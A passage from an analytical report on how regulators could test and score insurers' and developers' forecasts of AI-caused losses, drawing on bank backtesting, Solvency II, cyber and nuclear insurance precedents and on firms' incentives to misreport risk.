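Oestmann and Dickhaus address a different problem. A tester who learns from the whole record reacts slowly when forecasts become too low. They simulated normal losses whose volatility rose and fell over a cycle of 500 observations, while the forecaster assumed constant volatility. The forecasts were too low about 41% of the time, always in long stretches. With the rejection threshold of 3.5, a tester who chose each stake from the whole record detected the problem within 1,000 observations in 36% of simulations, compared with 65% for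 a tester who used only the latest 50 observations. The tester who used only the latest 50 did slightly worse when the forecasts were too low by a constant amount.

This result is useful for banks with daily data, but for quarterly AI losses, even the short memory of 50 observations covers twelve and a half years.

### Valid monitoring with few severe losses

E-values do protect the tester from the worst mistake in a quiet record, which is to declare a winner on too little evidence. After twenty quarters without a loss above A's VaR, a Diebold-Mariano test can produce an overwhelming win for A. If the tester instead bets against the hypothesis that B is at least as good, each quiet quarter multiplies the money by only 1.05. The total after all twenty is $2.68, far below $20, so the tester correctly concludes that the record doesn't show whether A is better.

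But even a valid test can take decades to show that A is wrong if the losses provide little evidence. If B is right, money bet on exceedances of A's VaR grows at an average compound rate of about 1.1% a quarter, so turning $1 into $20 takes about 280 quarters, or 70 years. Betting instead on losses above the true VaR of $20 million, which have a probability of 1.8% under A and 5% under B, takes more than 200 years. Betting directly against A's ES is faster because the payout depends on the size of the loss, but it still takes more than 50 years on average, even with the best constant stake. Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that tests with this kind of guarantee have less power than ordinary ones.

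A regulator should still prefer e-values for monitoring, since a very large loss or a cluster of exceedances can lead to an early rejection. After five years, though, it will usually still be unclear which forecaster is better.

### Whether a track record carries over to a new model

Suppose an insurer has five years of excellent scores, and its clients are about to switch to a new generation of AI models. No test can establish whether those scores are still a good guide to the accuracy of the insurer's forecasts. The new models might cause much the same losses as the old ones, or they might cause rare losses ten times as large. Every test gives the same result in both cases, because the data so far are identical.

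AI risk will often change during a test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that a cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars. A record of twenty quarters would span seven or eight such cycles, with an average of 0.13 expected exceedances in each. Restarting the record with every cycle would never leave it long enough to test anything, but continuing it would combine forecasts about quite different systems.

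One reason to give an old record some weight is that it may reflect a good method rather than lucky forecasts. An insurer that revised its forecasts promptly after each of seven model changes, and scored well afterwards, has shown some ability to cope with change. But the sample for judging that ability is the seven changes rather than the twenty quarters, and on average only about one of the seven would have been followed by an exceedance before the next change.

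How informative the old record remains also depends on the kind of change. If a retailer's refund agent gets a new model but keeps the same payment limits and human checks, the old record is probably still informative. If the agent can now also negotiate with suppliers, it can lose money in ways that nobody has forecast before. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Years of accurate forecasts about chatbots' refund mistakes would be very weak evidence that an insurer could forecast losses from that ability.

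A mistaken judgement could also affect all of an insurer's clients at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts AI models with employees, who don't all receive the same update at the same time. If an insurer's method fails on a widely used new model, its forecasts will be wrong for every client using that model.

The regulator can at least decide in advance which changes will start a new record. For example, a new record could start when an AI system gains permission to move money without human approval, or gains access to a new kind of system. If the model changes but the permissions stay the same, the old record could continue unless the regulator's technical staff find a relevant new capability. This rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would stop insurers from deciding after each upgrade whether their old scores still count.

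## Whether scoring makes developers and insurers report honestly

The comparisons so far assume that forecasters report what they believe, but a firm whose capital, share price or licence depends on its forecast may benefit from reporting something else. A strictly consistent score gives such a firm a reason to report honestly only under conditions that few developers or insurers meet.

### What strict consistency assumes

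Under a strictly consistent score, a forecaster who only wants the lowest expected score does best by reporting the true VaR and ES. Brehmer and Strokorb limit this claim to risk-neutral forecasters, who care about the average penalty but not how widely it varies. A risk-averse insurer would rather overstate ES, because a higher report reduces the log score's penalty after a disaster.

Capital rules push the other way. Suppose an insurer knows that its true VaR is $20 million and its true ES $60 million. The regulator charges it K for each point of its log score and also makes it hold capital equal to its reported ES, e, at a cost of 2.5% a quarter. If the insurer reports VaR correctly, its expected cost in $ millions is

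0.05 × K × (60/e − 1 + log e) + 0.025 × e.

The first term is lowest at a reported ES of 60, but it hardly changes near that point. The second term falls steadily as the reported ES falls, so the report that minimizes their sum is below the true ES, however large K is.

| Charge per point of score (K) | Cheapest ES to report | Extra charge after a $100 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $30 million | $40 million |
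| $125 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $540 million | $57 million | $760 million |

To keep the understatement to 5%, the regulator would have to charge $760 million for a loss of $100 million. It could avoid this by setting capital from a benchmark that the insurer doesn't control, and using the insurer's forecast only for scoring. But then capital wouldn't reflect anything the insurer knows about its clients that the benchmark leaves out.

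### Reasons to report high or low

A developer has an incentive to publish a low figure because it reassures shareholders and regulators and gives plaintiffs less evidence that the developer knew of a danger. A high figure could also lead to expensive delays. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position.

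Vague warnings carry much less legal risk for a company than numerical forecasts. Investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the company has disclosed, whereas a number could turn out to be wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors. A duty to warn shareholders is therefore unlikely to produce a usable forecast of harm to the public.

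A developer's public and private estimates can also differ in tone. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version the company called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was estimating research speed rather than losses, and the difference between the two versions doesn't prove an intent to mislead. Still, it is a good reason for a regulator to collect the internal forecast,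 with its date, before anyone drafts the public one.

A low loss forecast reduces an insurer's required capital and may make reinsurance cheaper, while a high one helps justify higher premiums. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) finds that financially weak insurers under-reserved (set aside too little money for claims) more than others, though probably not to avoid solvency monitoring. It also finds that insurers raised reserves to save tax and to reduce the effect of regulatory limits on premiums. An AI insurer's forecast could therefore be too low or too high for reasons unrelated to AI.

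### How banks responded to a penalty

Bank regulation is the closest existing test of whether scoring leads to honest reports, because supervisors already penalize banks for too many exceedances. The capital requirement for trading risk is a multiple of VaR, and the multiplier rises from 3 to as much as 4 if a bank has more than four exceedances in a year. A bank that understates VaR can therefore hold less capital at first, but it risks a higher requirement later.

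Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 497 quarterly records from large banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceedances a quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 that correct VaR forecasts at level 0.99 would have produced. But a bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceedances during it, which suggests that banks understated risk when capital was scarce.

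Begley and colleagues tested another explanation, that the models of troubled banks simply got worse, by comparing banks on either side of the four-exceedance line. Banks just above it had already faced many of the consequences of a bad record, so they had less to lose from further exceedances. They had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it, and model quality is unlikely to change so abruptly at that line. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, add that less-capitalized banks tend to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a softer simulation method also reported lower risk, although their actual risk was higher.

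The timing of the exceedances in the first study is discouraging for AI. The banks averaged 0.09 a quarter from 2002 to 2006, then 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. A bank could have understated its risk for years before the crisis with little chance of a penalty, even though supervisors had daily data. Nolde and Ziegel argue that comparative tests would give banks a better incentive to forecast accurately than calibration tests do. That is probably right for a bank choosing between models on their merits, but under a comparative test a bank can still save money by reporting less risk, because that lowers its capital requirement.

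### Judging managers on a few quiet years

The lower forecast scores better in quiet quarters, so forecaster A, who reports half the true VaR and ES, beats the truthful forecaster B on average log score in about 70% of one-year records and 59% of two-year records. A manager who knows the true values and expects a bonus for beating B next year therefore has an incentive to report A's numbers.

Deferring the bonus, the usual remedy, doesn't solve the problem, because A still beats B about half the time over five years, and many managers will have left by then. Making the bonus depend on the size of the lead helps, since B's rare wins are much larger than A's frequent ones. But the manager must then repay a large sum after a disaster, and may not have the money.

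### Losses larger than the firm

Firms also have little reason to count losses beyond what they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. In the running example, a firm with assets of $100 million would face an ES of only $42 million on its own payments, compared with $60 million for the harm it causes.

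Limited liability also weakens the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the regulator turns scores into fines, and a large enough loss bankrupts the firm. The firm then pays everything it has whichever forecast it filed, so the worst quarters, which give B most of its advantage, no longer affect the firm's choice between A and B. If the firm goes bankrupt at losses above about $70 million, which occur only about once in 33 years, A's expected fine is as low as B's. At any lower bankruptcy threshold, A's expected fine is lower than B's.

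One remedy is to require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person weighs more of the risk when deciding whether to go ahead. But if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, cover can make customers less careful, and a minimum-asset rule may work better. Either rule can also shut out people whose activity would do more good than harm.

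Compulsory insurance moves the forecasting problem to an insurer, whose assets are limited too. For the largest losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by AI developers. A mutual would give developers a reason to check one another's forecasts, because they would share the losses. Catastrophe bonds raise the money in advance. A government backstop would protect victims, but could leave insurers with even less reason to forecast the losses that taxpayers cover.

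A regulator could also collect a deposit before the first quarter and deduct fines from it. But the log score has no upper limit, so no deposit covers every possible fine. If the regulator caps fines at the deposit, the capped score is no longer strictly consistent.

### Rewards for the best rank

Suppose a regulator gives a contract to the insurer with the lowest average score, and one insurer reports the true Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. A rival that reports both 5% too low, at $19 million and $57 million, scores better in about 95% of quarters. It wins about 81% of one-year contests and 70% of five-year contests. The first insurer can anticipate this and report even lower numbers.

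Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate the problem using two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she considers 80% likely. Real competitors also report strategically. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

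Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honest reporting strictly better than every false report. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can submit infinitely many different reports, so some false reports must do as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery weighted by the scores. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, the first wins with probability

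1/2 + (her score − the other's score)/2.

Under a quadratic score, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports that figure and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honest reporting gives her the better chance, but the result is still close to a coin toss, which would be hard to defend as a way of licensing insurers. A second version holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster as the number of events grows, if forecasters regard the events as independent. But severe AI losses are rare, and a flaw in a shared model could make them dependent. The joint score for VaR and ES is also unbounded, so it can't be used to set the lottery's odds. The regulator would have to score a different forecast, such as the probability of a loss above $20 million.

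Approving every firm that passes a test avoids a contest for first place, but each firm then maximizes its chance of passing instead of its expected score. Requiring firms to prove that they beat a benchmark doesn't solve this by itself, because a forecast just below the benchmark can pass a Diebold-Mariano test after a period without severe losses. Testing with e-values guards against that but requires a long wait.

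### Forecasts that change the losses

Scoring theory usually assumes that forecasters can't influence what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites an explicit 1956 statement of this assumption. It gives the counterexample of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts governments to act, which prevents the rise.

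Suppose a regulator orders safeguards whenever a developer reports an ES of $45 million or more, and the safeguards halve every loss. Without them, ES is $60 million. Any report of $45 million or more lowers the true ES to $30 million, and any lower report leaves it at $60 million, so no report can match the true ES.

A developer gets the lowest expected log score by reporting a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $45 million. That report triggers the safeguards, and the reported ES is then 50% higher than the actual ES with the safeguards in place. Reporting a VaR of $20 million and an ES slightly below $45 million avoids the safeguards and raises the expected score by only 0.033 a quarter. A developer who finds the safeguards expensive will probably report the lower ES.

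Comparing scores can also penalize a forecaster for a useful warning. If the regulator acts on B's forecast and losses halve, A's numbers become exactly right, and A has the better expected score.

Even if an honest answer exists, it may not score best. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the best-scoring report generally differs from what the forecaster would believe after making it. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no events, they can design scores that bring the best report as close to honesty as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence. They show that no score can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there are with dollar losses. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) proposes scores that discourage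 manipulation in a model with audits, but these also cover only yes-or-no events.

Conditional forecasts help more. The developer reports one pair of VaR and ES for losses with safeguards and another for losses without them, and the tester scores only the pair that matches the regulator's decision. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct answer exists if the forecast affects losses only through that decision.

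When a developer forecasts losses with and without safeguards, the tester can score only the forecasts for the option the regulator chooses. A developer who wants to avoid safeguards can therefore claim that they would make no difference. If the regulator believes this and doesn't order them, no outcome will contradict the claim. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition, in which one forecaster's gain is the other's loss, and proves that forecasters then have no incentive to steer the decision. The proof covers forecasters who compete only for accuracy, not a developer who would have to pay for the safeguards, so at least one forecaster should come from outside the firm. The regulator could also order safeguards at random in some cases to test both forecasts, but few regulators would knowingly leave a dangerous system unprotected for that purpose.

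### Control over the loss record

A firm can also improve its score by changing which losses the tester sees, since hiding one severe loss can help the score as much as years without one.

The simplest way for a firm to game the scoring is to choose what to forecast. If it files forecasts like A's for three independent products, there is about an 88% chance that at least one scores better than the true forecast over five years, and the firm can then publicize only the best result. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a forecast for every system above an exposure threshold, registering all the forecasts before the period starts, and continuing to count losses from systems the firm withdraws. A firm could still split a product into parts that each fall below the threshold.

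Firms can also dispute whether AI caused a loss. In the specimen forecast, an independent adjuster with access to the agents' logs decides whether it did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. That would improve the evidence. But a report that blames an AI system could help later plaintiffs, so the firm's lawyers will prefer vague wording.

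Access alone doesn't let the public check the adjuster's decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. A loss adjuster should have at least those rights and the right to publish the final loss figure.

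The third method is delay. A firm gains nothing just by leaving a claim open if the adjuster estimates every claim still open at a fixed cut-off date. But the firm may hold the evidence the adjuster needs. If it withholds its logs, the regulator could let the adjuster use the claimant's figure, although claimants would then have a reason to exaggerate. Neither rule helps if the firm and its customer settle in secret before the adjuster learns of the loss.

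## How banks and insurers check estimates of rare losses

For decades, supervisors of banks and insurers have had to judge forecasts of rare losses. They check forecasts of daily trading losses by counting how often losses exceed the forecast. Such a count could take centuries for fraud, hurricanes and cyberattacks, so for these they mostly examine the model and the reasoning behind it.

### Trading losses

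The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases the capital requirement on ES at level 0.975. A bank calculates ES over ten days and scales it up for positions that take longer to sell. It then calibrates the result to the worst twelve months for its current portfolio in a record going back to at least 2007. Because the final figure reflects a crisis year, a tester couldn't fairly score it against ordinary outcomes, even with the joint score for VaR and ES.

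The backtest uses a different number, the one-day VaR at level 0.99. Under the backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares this VaR with its results over the past 250 trading days. It counts exceedances twice, using first its actual profit or loss and then the result it would have had by keeping the previous evening's positions all day. The larger count applies, and a day with missing data counts as an exceedance.

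| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The older multipliers of 3 to 4 applied to VaR, not ES. The supervisor may also forbid a bank in the red zone from using its model. A single trading desk must switch to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceedances at level 0.99 or more than 30 at level 0.975. Both limits are nearly five times the expected number.

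The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the test covers only one day because a bank's positions change so much over a longer period that comparing the forecast with the result would mean little. A quarterly AI forecast has the same problem, because a retailer can double the refunds its AI agents handle before the quarter ends.

Even with 250 observations, the count is often misleading. A correct model has a 10.8% chance of falling outside the green zone. If losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should, the model still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone and a 97% chance of staying out of the red zone. The Basel Committee concluded that no single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so it chose three zones.

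The multipliers also assume fairly mild tails. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest that the reported VaR is really the VaR at level 0.98. For normally distributed losses, VaR at level 0.99 is about 13% higher than at 0.98, and the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. The Basel Committee acknowledges that fat tails may require larger increases. With the running example's tail index of 1.5, the correct increase would be 2^(2/3), or 59%, which is more than even the red zone adds.

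Even with daily data on outcomes, supervisors also require each trading desk to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. The bank feeds the day's market movements into its risk model and compares the resulting profits with those from the systems its traders use. For a green result, the rank correlation between the two must be above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions below 0.09. The test checks whether the model values positions correctly once the market has moved, not whether it predicts the moves. An AI insurer could run a similar check after an incident by entering the facts into its cost model and comparing the estimate with the loss adjuster's figure.

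If a risk factor has too little price data for the ES model, the bank must hold capital against a stress scenario instead. If it can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. The Basel Committee generally does not treat a risk factor as modellable if the bank sets its parameters by judgment. Most kinds of severe AI loss would not qualify as modellable today, because their parameters would have to be set that way.

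No supervisor appears to have adopted a comparative test of VaR and ES. In 2017, Nolde and Ziegel described calibration tests as current regulatory practice and argued for adding comparative ones, but the Basel chapters contain none. Britain's bank regulator, the PRA, proposed to implement the Basel standards for ES models. A bank may run other statistical tests if it wants to, including a comparative one such as the Diebold-Mariano test. One reason supervisors haven't adopted a comparative test may be that ES tests are still unsettled. Oestmann and Dickhaus complain that many of them need restrictive assumptions, a fixed sample size or a very long record.

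### Operational risk and the withdrawn models

Under the Basel II capital accord of 2004, banks could use their own models to estimate operational losses, such as those from fraud or failed systems. Under this option, called the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), the model had to produce a capital figure comparable to VaR at level 0.999 over one year. A bank needed five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

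Suppose a bank has 25 operational losses above $100,000 each year, so five years of data give it 125. To estimate the loss that a single event exceeds only once in a thousand years, it has to extrapolate to the largest of about 25,000 losses. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, that loss is $86 million. But an estimate of 1.5 from 125 losses has a 95% interval from about 1.24 to 1.76, and the corresponding capital figures run from $359 million down to $31 million. This range assumes that the bank has chosen the right type of distribution, which it can't know.

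Observed losses couldn't narrow the range of estimates. If a one-year VaR at level 0.999 is correct, there is a 99% chance that no loss will exceed it in ten years. If losses exceed the reported figure ten times as often as they should, that chance is still 90%.

Validation therefore concentrated on what went into the model. Banks had to combine their own loss data with losses at other banks, scenarios from expert workshops, and assessments of their business and internal controls. Reviewers who hadn't built the model checked whether the loss records were complete and how well the fitted curve matched the largest losses. They also varied the assumptions to see how much the capital figure changed, and compared the scenarios with real events elsewhere. Supervisors wanted evidence that managers used the model to run the bank, since a model that only the capital department uses is easier to manipulate.

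These checks can catch careless work, but they can't show which of two careful models is right. In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed withdrawing the AMA because the models were complex and banks' practices varied too widely to allow comparison of their results, which had damaged confidence in capital ratios. The Committee based its case on the differences between models rather than on a failed backtest. The final rules of December 2017 abolished the approach.

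The replacement is a formula. It starts from a measure of the bank's income and charges 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest. For larger banks, it then multiplies this charge by

ln[exp(1) − 1 + (loss component / charge)^0.8],

where the loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over ten years. The multiplier is 1 if the loss component equals the charge. If the loss component is twice the charge, the multiplier is 1.24, so doubling a bank's past losses raises its capital by only about a quarter. National supervisors may also fix the multiplier at 1, as the European Union and Britain chose to do, and past losses then have no effect.

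The formula made banks comparable, but it did not use forecasts of their losses. An AI regulator who can't choose between insurers' models could similarly base a capital charge on AI revenue or use. That would be simple to enforce, but two firms with equal revenue would hold equal capital even if one had much safer systems.

### Insurance capital and catastrophe models

Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, sets the capital requirement equal to the one-year VaR at level 0.995, a loss that should be exceeded only once in 200 years. The Swiss Solvency Test uses the one-year ES at level 0.99. For normally distributed losses the two nearly agree, at 2.58 and 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The gap is larger for heavy-tailed losses, which are the hardest to estimate. With a tail index of 1.5, the Swiss figure is 1.9 times the European one.

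Under Solvency II, an insurer may use its own model if the supervisor approves it. Article 124 of the directive requires the insurer to test the model's results against experience, but a loss larger than the model's estimate is expected only once in 200 years, so the article also requires checks on the data, on the model's stability and on its sensitivity to key assumptions. Every year the insurer must explain the sources of its profits and losses and show how the model's categories of risk account for them. In a reverse stress test, another common exercise, experts assume that the insurer has failed and consider what could have caused it. If they name a plausible event that the model leaves out, the insurer has found an error without having to wait for the loss.

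Modellers can check each stage of a catastrophe model separately because each has its own evidence. A hurricane model simulates storms, estimates the wind at each building, converts wind into damage, and applies the policy terms to find the insured loss. Modellers can compare simulated landfalls with more than a century of storm records. They can also test the damage estimates against the thousands of claims that a single hurricane can produce, although that hurricane provides only one data point on annual losses.

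In Florida, a state commission reviews hurricane models before insurers can rely on them to justify property rates. Its reviewers include meteorologists, engineers, statisticians, actuaries and computer scientists. Modellers also run their models on the same set of insured properties, so that any differences in the results come from the models. But the models are fitted to the same few severe storms, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

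An AI loss model could have similar stages: how often an agent acts, how often it fails, how often a human or another control catches the failure, and how much an uncaught failure costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using an agent's performance test scores as a pricing input, and those scores would provide evidence about the failure rate. But errors in the stages multiply, so if the estimates of the failure rate, the share of failures that escape the controls and the average cost are each half the true value, the estimated expected loss is one-eighth of the true value. Checking the stages separately also provides little evidence about how many clients one fault would affect at once, which probably matters most for ES.

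### Cyber catastrophe models

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI insurance because software changes and attackers adapt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for advanced AI, collects published estimates of catastrophic cyber losses. Four of them show how much the estimates depend on the definitions used.

| Year and coverage | Losses counted | Basis | Estimate |
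|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, financial sector worldwide | Economic | 1-in-100-year loss | $270–350 billion |
| 2019, United States | Insured | Selected scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2023, United States | Insured | 1-in-250-year loss | $30 billion |
| 2023, United States | Economic, over five years | Selected scenarios | $1,100 billion |

The highest estimate is 46 times the lowest, but the estimates measure different things. The same work suggests that estimates with matching definitions may differ by no more than a factor of ten. The two figures for insured American losses are much closer than that, though only one has a stated probability. Measuring how much the vendors disagree would require running their models on the same policies, as hurricane modellers do in Florida.

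*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also uses past outcomes to argue that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. This is good evidence that premiums covered ordinary years and one bad event, but poor evidence about the tail, because NotPetya cost a tenth of the 1-in-250-year estimate in the table. Exclusions and low limits on catastrophic events also helped keep claims down.

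Cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes the rise to the Covid-19 pandemic and treats it as a failure to price pandemics rather than cyberattacks. The paper may be right about the cause, but insurers paid these claims under cyber policies, so a tester would have to count them against the cyber forecasts. Otherwise, forecasters could excuse any bad year by tracing it to something they hadn't been trying to predict.

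In the worst failures, there may be no forecast to score. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. They then paid $32.5 billion for the attacks. Existing policies that cover AI losses without mentioning them could surprise insurers in the same way.

### The nuclear precedent

The evidence that early nuclear insurance was priced accurately is weaker than *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests. The paper calls the pricing "remarkably accurate" despite very limited data, based on the earlier comparison between the 1 in 400 reactor-years implied by premiums and the 1 in 20,000 in the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. If insurers did price the risk that well with almost no accidents to learn from, AI insurers might too.

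Insurers never published their estimates of the probability of a costly reactor accident, so researchers inferred them from prices. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) uses a method that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973. For cover between $40 million and $95 million, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million of cover. Denenberg assumed that 58% of the premium, or $580, was available for claims. Dividing $580 by $1 million gives a chance of about 1 in 1,700 per reactor-year that an accident would lead to claims above $40 million.

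The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 led to $25 million in damage claims. Wood uses it as a test by comparing the estimates for an accident of that size.

| Basis | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Insurers' premiums | 1 in 1,060 |
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 33,000 |
| Experience: one accident in 500 reactor-years | 1 in 500 |

The insurers' estimate was off by a factor of two and the government study's by a factor of 66. A simple Poisson calculation makes exactly one accident in 500 reactor-years about twenty times as likely under the insurers' figure as under the study's, which is substantial evidence against the study. But a single accident is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate between about one in 90 and one in 20,000 reactor-years, so it can't show that the premiums were accurate. Wood found that the accident supported the estimate from the Union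 of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, even better than the insurers' estimate. The group had made rough corrections to the study that raised its estimated losses about sixtyfold.

A premium may also be a poor guide to what insurers believed. The calculation assumes that they earned no unusual profit and charged nothing extra for bearing risk. The manager of the insurance pools had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, so the 1 in 1,700 figure may reflect a minimum price rather than an estimate of danger. American Nuclear Insurers' *About us* also records that the pool refunded some reserve premiums years before the accident, so the original premium overstated the final price.

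The figure of 1 in 400 is for damage to a reactor's core, and whether it was later confirmed is disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1992 report from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, as showing that insurers had been more accurate than the government study. But that report, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), mainly shows that the risk fell after the 1970s. Taylor warns that the absolute level of risk is very uncertain, and doesn't compare it with insurers' premiums.

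An earlier study of near-accidents, reported by the NRC (1982), fits the insurers' figure better. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. However, an industry review described by the NRC (1983) found this estimate thirty times too high. Dividing by thirty gives about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700, which is closer to the government study's figure than to the insurers'. The review probably understated the earlier risk, because it counted additional years of operation without adding the near-accidents from those years and gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island. Still, whether the insurers' figure looks accurate depends on which of these estimates it is compared with.

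None of this evidence concerns the far tail. Inferences from premiums apply only up to the coverage limit, which was $95 million in 1973 and $140 million at the time of the accident. The Reactor Safety Study's worst case included $14 billion in property damage. Insurers refused to cover larger accidents, which Wood points out could mean that they thought such accidents likely, or only that they couldn't spread the loss. The precedent suggests that underwriters can judge the frequency of a moderately severe accident to within perhaps a factor of ten, but it is not evidence that they can estimate ES for uncapped losses.

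American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each nuclear site and adds surcharges based on what they find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the insurer's ratings from these inspections correlate with the regulator's assessments and with a mostly private safety index that the industry compiles. This agreement is evidence that the insurer can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, even without accidents to count.

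### Whether AI losses resemble the daily or the annual case

Supervisors have relied on outcomes only where a correct forecast fails often enough to be informative.

| Forecast | Level and period | Expected exceedances in ten years | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | 0.99, one day | 25 | Count of exceedances |
| Specimen AI forecast | 0.95, one quarter | 2 | None yet |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 0.99, one year | 0.1 | Review of the model |
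| Solvency II | 0.995, one year | 0.05 | Review of the model |
| Operational risk under the AMA | 0.999, one year | 0.01 | Review of the model, then a formula |

The specimen forecast for the retailer's refund agents has far more expected exceedances than the annual forecasts, but only because it uses a less extreme level and a shorter period. In other respects, forecasts of AI losses are harder to check. Claims in the specimen are given up to three years to develop, whereas a bank knows its trading loss by the evening. Evidence about an AI agent may also be out of date after the next model release, while hurricane modellers can still use storm records from a century ago.

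Frequent, small AI losses could be checked much as a bank checks its daily trading losses. A retailer could forecast its agents' refund errors every day and count how often the actual errors exceed the forecast. A good record would show that the insurer understands ordinary mistakes, but not what happens when every agent makes the same mistake at once, just as a bank's good record on quiet trading days reveals little about a crash.

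For severe losses, a regulator will therefore have to rely mainly on reviewing models, as insurance supervisors do. Such reviews can fail, as they did under the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) for banks. Each bank applied its own model to its own losses, so nobody could tell whether a low figure reflected good controls or convenient assumptions. An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by making every insurer run its model on the same set of hypothetical clients before approving any of the models.

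## Ways to get more evidence from a short record

A regulator who relies mainly on reviewing models can still get more evidence from a few years of outcomes than one quarterly test at level 0.95 provides. The methods for doing this either use something more common in place of severe losses or add somebody's judgment. Each therefore depends on an assumption about how the extra evidence relates to severe losses, and that assumption is usually the weak point.

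### Scoring less extreme losses

The simplest method is to lower the level. For VaR forecasts, Coelho shows that the number of periods needed to tell two forecasters apart grows as the tail gets narrower, while the number of exceedances needed stays about the same. Exceedances are four times as frequent at level 0.80 as at 0.95, so a comparison takes about one-fourth as long.

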